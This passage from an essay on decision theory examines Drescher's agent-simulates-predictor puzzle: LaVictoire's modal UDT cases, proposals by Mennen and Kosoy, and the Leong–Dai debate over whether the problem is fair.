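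In the new case 1, modal UDT searches all of ZFC and the predictor uses PA+Π₁. The agent's action depends on which of its searches succeed. "This search fails" is a Π₁ sentence, so the lemma applies to the agent's action. ZFC therefore proves that the predictor is right about that action, and the tests again reduce to those for a simulating predictor. The agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. LaVictoire appeals here to the consistency of ZFC, but with unlimited searches the argument again requires ZFC to be sound.

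The earlier calculation, in which the predictor knew which searches fail and the agent searched only in PA, had the same outcome and didn't require trust either. The predictor's proof doesn't harm the agent because it uses Π₁ axioms that ZFC may lack, such as the statement that the agent's own searches fail. In the finite version, the proof was too long for the agent to find.

The new case 2 gives the agent PA+Π₁ and the predictor ZFC. The lemma covers the question of whether ZFC proves that the agent one-boxes, so PA+Π₁ proves the right answer and the agent learns what is in the box. By the same steps as before, ZFC proves that the agent two-boxes whether the box is full or empty. The predictor finds this proof and leaves the box empty. Both of LaVictoire's verdicts still hold.

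### Whether two-boxing is a mistake in case 2

A comment under LaVictoire's post partly defends the losing agent. In case 2, as in Slepnev's model, the agent's theory can't prove that the predictor's theory is consistent. A predictor with an inconsistent theory might fill the box whatever the agent did. If the agent can't rule this out, two-boxing is arguably right.

The same comment still gives a reason to worry. The agent's theory, PA, proves "if I one-box, I get $0" but not "if I one-box, I get $1,000,000". Proving both could be explained by a spurious proof about an action that the agent provably avoids, and proving neither would just mean that the agent was ignorant. But the $0 statement follows from what the agent has established about the box. It isn't spurious in the usual sense, because PA can't prove that the agent two-boxes. If it could, modal UDT would act against the proof.

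The defence fails because the agent still two-boxes when it has no doubt about the predictor's consistency. In another worked calculation, the agent uses a theory S that proves ZFC sound, and its search remains unlimited. If the predictor had filled the box, it would have found a ZFC proof that the agent one-boxes. The agent could then check the predictor's run, prove in S that the box is full, and take both boxes, which would make the proof's conclusion false. So the box is empty, S proves that it is, and the agent two-boxes for $1,000 as before. It two-boxes because it can work out the prediction before it has settled on an action.

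A more radical defence is that there is nothing to explain. When Slepnev put Drescher's puzzle on a list of open problems in decision theory, Vladimir Nesov replied that the predictor is in effect a rock, because its prediction doesn't depend on the agent's decision. The story stipulates that it predicts two-boxing. On this view, comparing the agent with others who would have found a full box means comparing different problems. Slepnev sided with Drescher, writing that a human can win in this situation, UDT can't, and nobody yet fully understood what that implied.

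Wei Dai answered the rock argument about thirteen years later by pointing out that the predictor reasons about the agent. It concludes that the agent, given enough computing power, will simulate the prediction, take it as known, and prefer two-boxing whatever the prediction was. In a later discussion, a sceptic challenged Nesov's side with a joke about a one-line program that always defects, with a code comment that it does so only because it knows its opponent will defect.

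LaVictoire's case 2 favours Dai here, because the predictor's output depends on the agent. It fills the box for `return 1`, since there is a very short proof that this agent one-boxes, and leaves it empty for modal UDT, since it finds a proof that modal UDT two-boxes. Nesov's point still holds for an agent that is already running, which can't become a different program. But someone choosing which agent to run has good reason to care that the predictor treats them differently.

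### Deciding before the simulation is finished

A participant in the same discussion suggested that the agent could avoid losing the million by choosing not to simulate the predictor. Slepnev replied that the existing formal versions of UDT have no concept of "stop thinking". Modal UDT has to exhaust its search for a way to get $1,001,000 before it looks for a way to get the million. In case 1 the agent stops in time only because a programmer gave it a limit.

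One way around this is to let the agent learn the prediction but choose its response to each possible prediction in advance. Another participant drew Drescher's puzzle this way, as a game tree much like the one for transparent boxes. One-boxing whatever the prediction is then wins, unless the predictor almost always fills the box for a contrary agent, which two-boxes when the simulation shows a full box and one-boxes when it shows an empty one. If the predictor fills the box for such an agent with probability y, the agent earns $1,001,000 times y on average, which beats $1,000,000 only if y exceeds 1000/1001.

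Slepnev objected that the diagram leaves the difficult part unspecified. The agent deduces the prediction instead of observing it, so a theory would have to specify how the agent should treat a deduced fact as if it could have been different. Dai calls an agent that can do this "logically updateless". He thinks the obvious lesson of the puzzle is that agents should have this property, but that how to achieve it without causing other problems is an open question.

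Alex Mennen proposed an algorithm that partly solves the problem. It uses logical uncertainty, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that the agent hasn't yet proved or refuted. The agent estimates each action's expected payoff, first with little computing power and then with more, and it can commit to an action along the way. In Drescher's puzzle, it can commit to one-boxing while it still has too little computing power to simulate the predictor. The predictor can follow the agent's reasoning up to that moment and then prove that the agent will one-box, whatever the agent computes afterwards.

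The proposal also includes a counterpart of the chicken rule. If the agent's estimates lead to a contradiction about an action, the action counts as infinitely good. Vanessa Kosoy doubted that this could work with probabilities, set out to explain why, and ended up concluding that it does. She suggested that the agent maximise

E[U | A()=a] − T·log Pr[A()=a],

where the first term is the expected payoff given action a and T is a small positive constant. The second term grows without limit as the probability of an action approaches zero, so the agent is drawn to any action it is nearly certain not to take. With T at $100 and natural logarithms, for example, an action with a probability of one in ten billion gets a bonus of about $2,300. This softens the rule that Benson-Tilsen had found hard to transfer to probabilities.

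Readers soon proposed harder versions of the puzzle. In one, the agent gets nothing unless it outputs a full simulation of the predictor along with its choice. Mennen thought the agent could still commit to one-boxing first and finish the simulation later, although the algorithm would have to learn to treat the two parts of its output separately. He had no good answer to another version, in which the simulation is the key to an encrypted description of the problem, so the agent can't know there are boxes to choose between until it has simulated the predictor.

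The more serious gap concerns a predictor with stronger axioms and more computing power than the algorithm. A reader asked Mennen for a proof that the algorithm one-boxes in that case if it considers the predictor's axioms probably consistent, but he had none. He had mentioned the difficulty in his write-up, and on reflection he thought it was worse than he had first imagined.

The trouble comes from conditioning on an action the agent hardly ever takes. Suppose the agent is almost certain to one-box. If it two-boxed, either it blundered or the predictor's axioms are inconsistent, in which case the predictor might fill the box regardless. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of two-boxing through a blunder is one in ten billion, and the chance of two-boxing while an inconsistent predictor fills the box is one in a million. Given that the agent two-boxes, the box is then full with a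 probability of 99.99 percent, and the expected payoff is about $1,000,900. One-boxing yields at most $1,000,000, so the agent two-boxes.

With these payoffs, the agent goes wrong whenever the second explanation is more than 999 times as likely as the first. So the algorithm behaves sensibly only if the agent doesn't trust itself too much. Mennen expected this limit on self-trust to be disastrous in problems with several steps, where an agent has to rely on its own later choices. He wanted to replace the conditional expectation with something closer to a counterfactual, but had no coherent way to specify it. Soares and Fallenstein had run into the same problem when they looked for an account of counterpossibles.

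### Whether the problem is fair

If no known agent handles case 2 well without special treatment, the problem itself may be unfair. Chris Leong's *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* (2018) starts from a criterion used for functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, that the prediction should depend only on what the agent decides, not on how it decides. Leong accepts that Newcomb's problem meets this criterion but doubts that Drescher's puzzle does, because its predictor can only predict agents whose algorithms are simple enough.

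By this criterion, LaVictoire's swap turns a fair problem into an unfair one. In case 1, any two programs that stop and return the same action get the same payoff, because PA can check every finished run. In case 2, a program might one-box only after a computation whose result has no ZFC proof of L symbols or fewer. Its box would be empty, while the box for `return 1` would be full. But this unfairness doesn't explain why modal UDT loses, because the predictor has no difficulty predicting modal UDT's action correctly.

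Dai's answer to Leong was that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one. He believes that Drescher distilled the puzzle from a bargaining game, and quotes a description of it in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, both players get what they wrote, in dollars, and otherwise they get nothing. A human plays against a UDT agent that can simulate the human completely. The human reasons that such a good predictor will foresee any demand and adapt to it, and writes 9. The agent foresees the 9 and writes 1. (The description credits the game to Slepnev's 2011 work. Dai couldn't find it there, and thinks he was the first to bring it up as a difficulty for UDT.)

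Leong replied that real situations can be unfair too, and that greater power sometimes harms an agent that interacts with other agents. He suspected that a theory that did well on such problems would do badly on others. Dai disagreed, arguing that if one theory handles these problems and another handles the rest, a third could combine them by identifying the kind of problem and applying the right theory.

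That argument is less secure than it looks, because a combined theory may not exist even though its two halves do. For each of LaVictoire's two mirrored problems, there is a simple agent that wins, but no modal agent can recognise which problem it faces in a way that the predictor can follow.

Slepnev leaned towards Leong's view. He had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT: single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. The three are basically equivalent, and Drescher's puzzle doesn't translate into any of them. None covers programs without oracles, and he left open whether a better class could.

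Another answer to Leong is to repeat the puzzle, which makes it fair. The agent and the predictor go through a long series of instances, each with more computing power available, so that both know what happened in all the earlier ones. The predictor is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns from patterns among those already settled. If the agent follows a fixed policy, the predictor eventually learns it, whatever the agent's source code looks like. The payoff then depends only on the policy, and an agent that keeps one-boxing will eventually find the box full.

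An agent far more powerful than its predictor could work out each prediction and do the opposite, so it isn't clear why the agent should believe that the predictor will be right the first time. A participant in a later discussion argued that the agent would have to learn this from experience, for instance by meeting many predictors in turn. But the same experience would teach it that the box is full when it one-boxes and empty when it doesn't, so it would have no reason to take both boxes.
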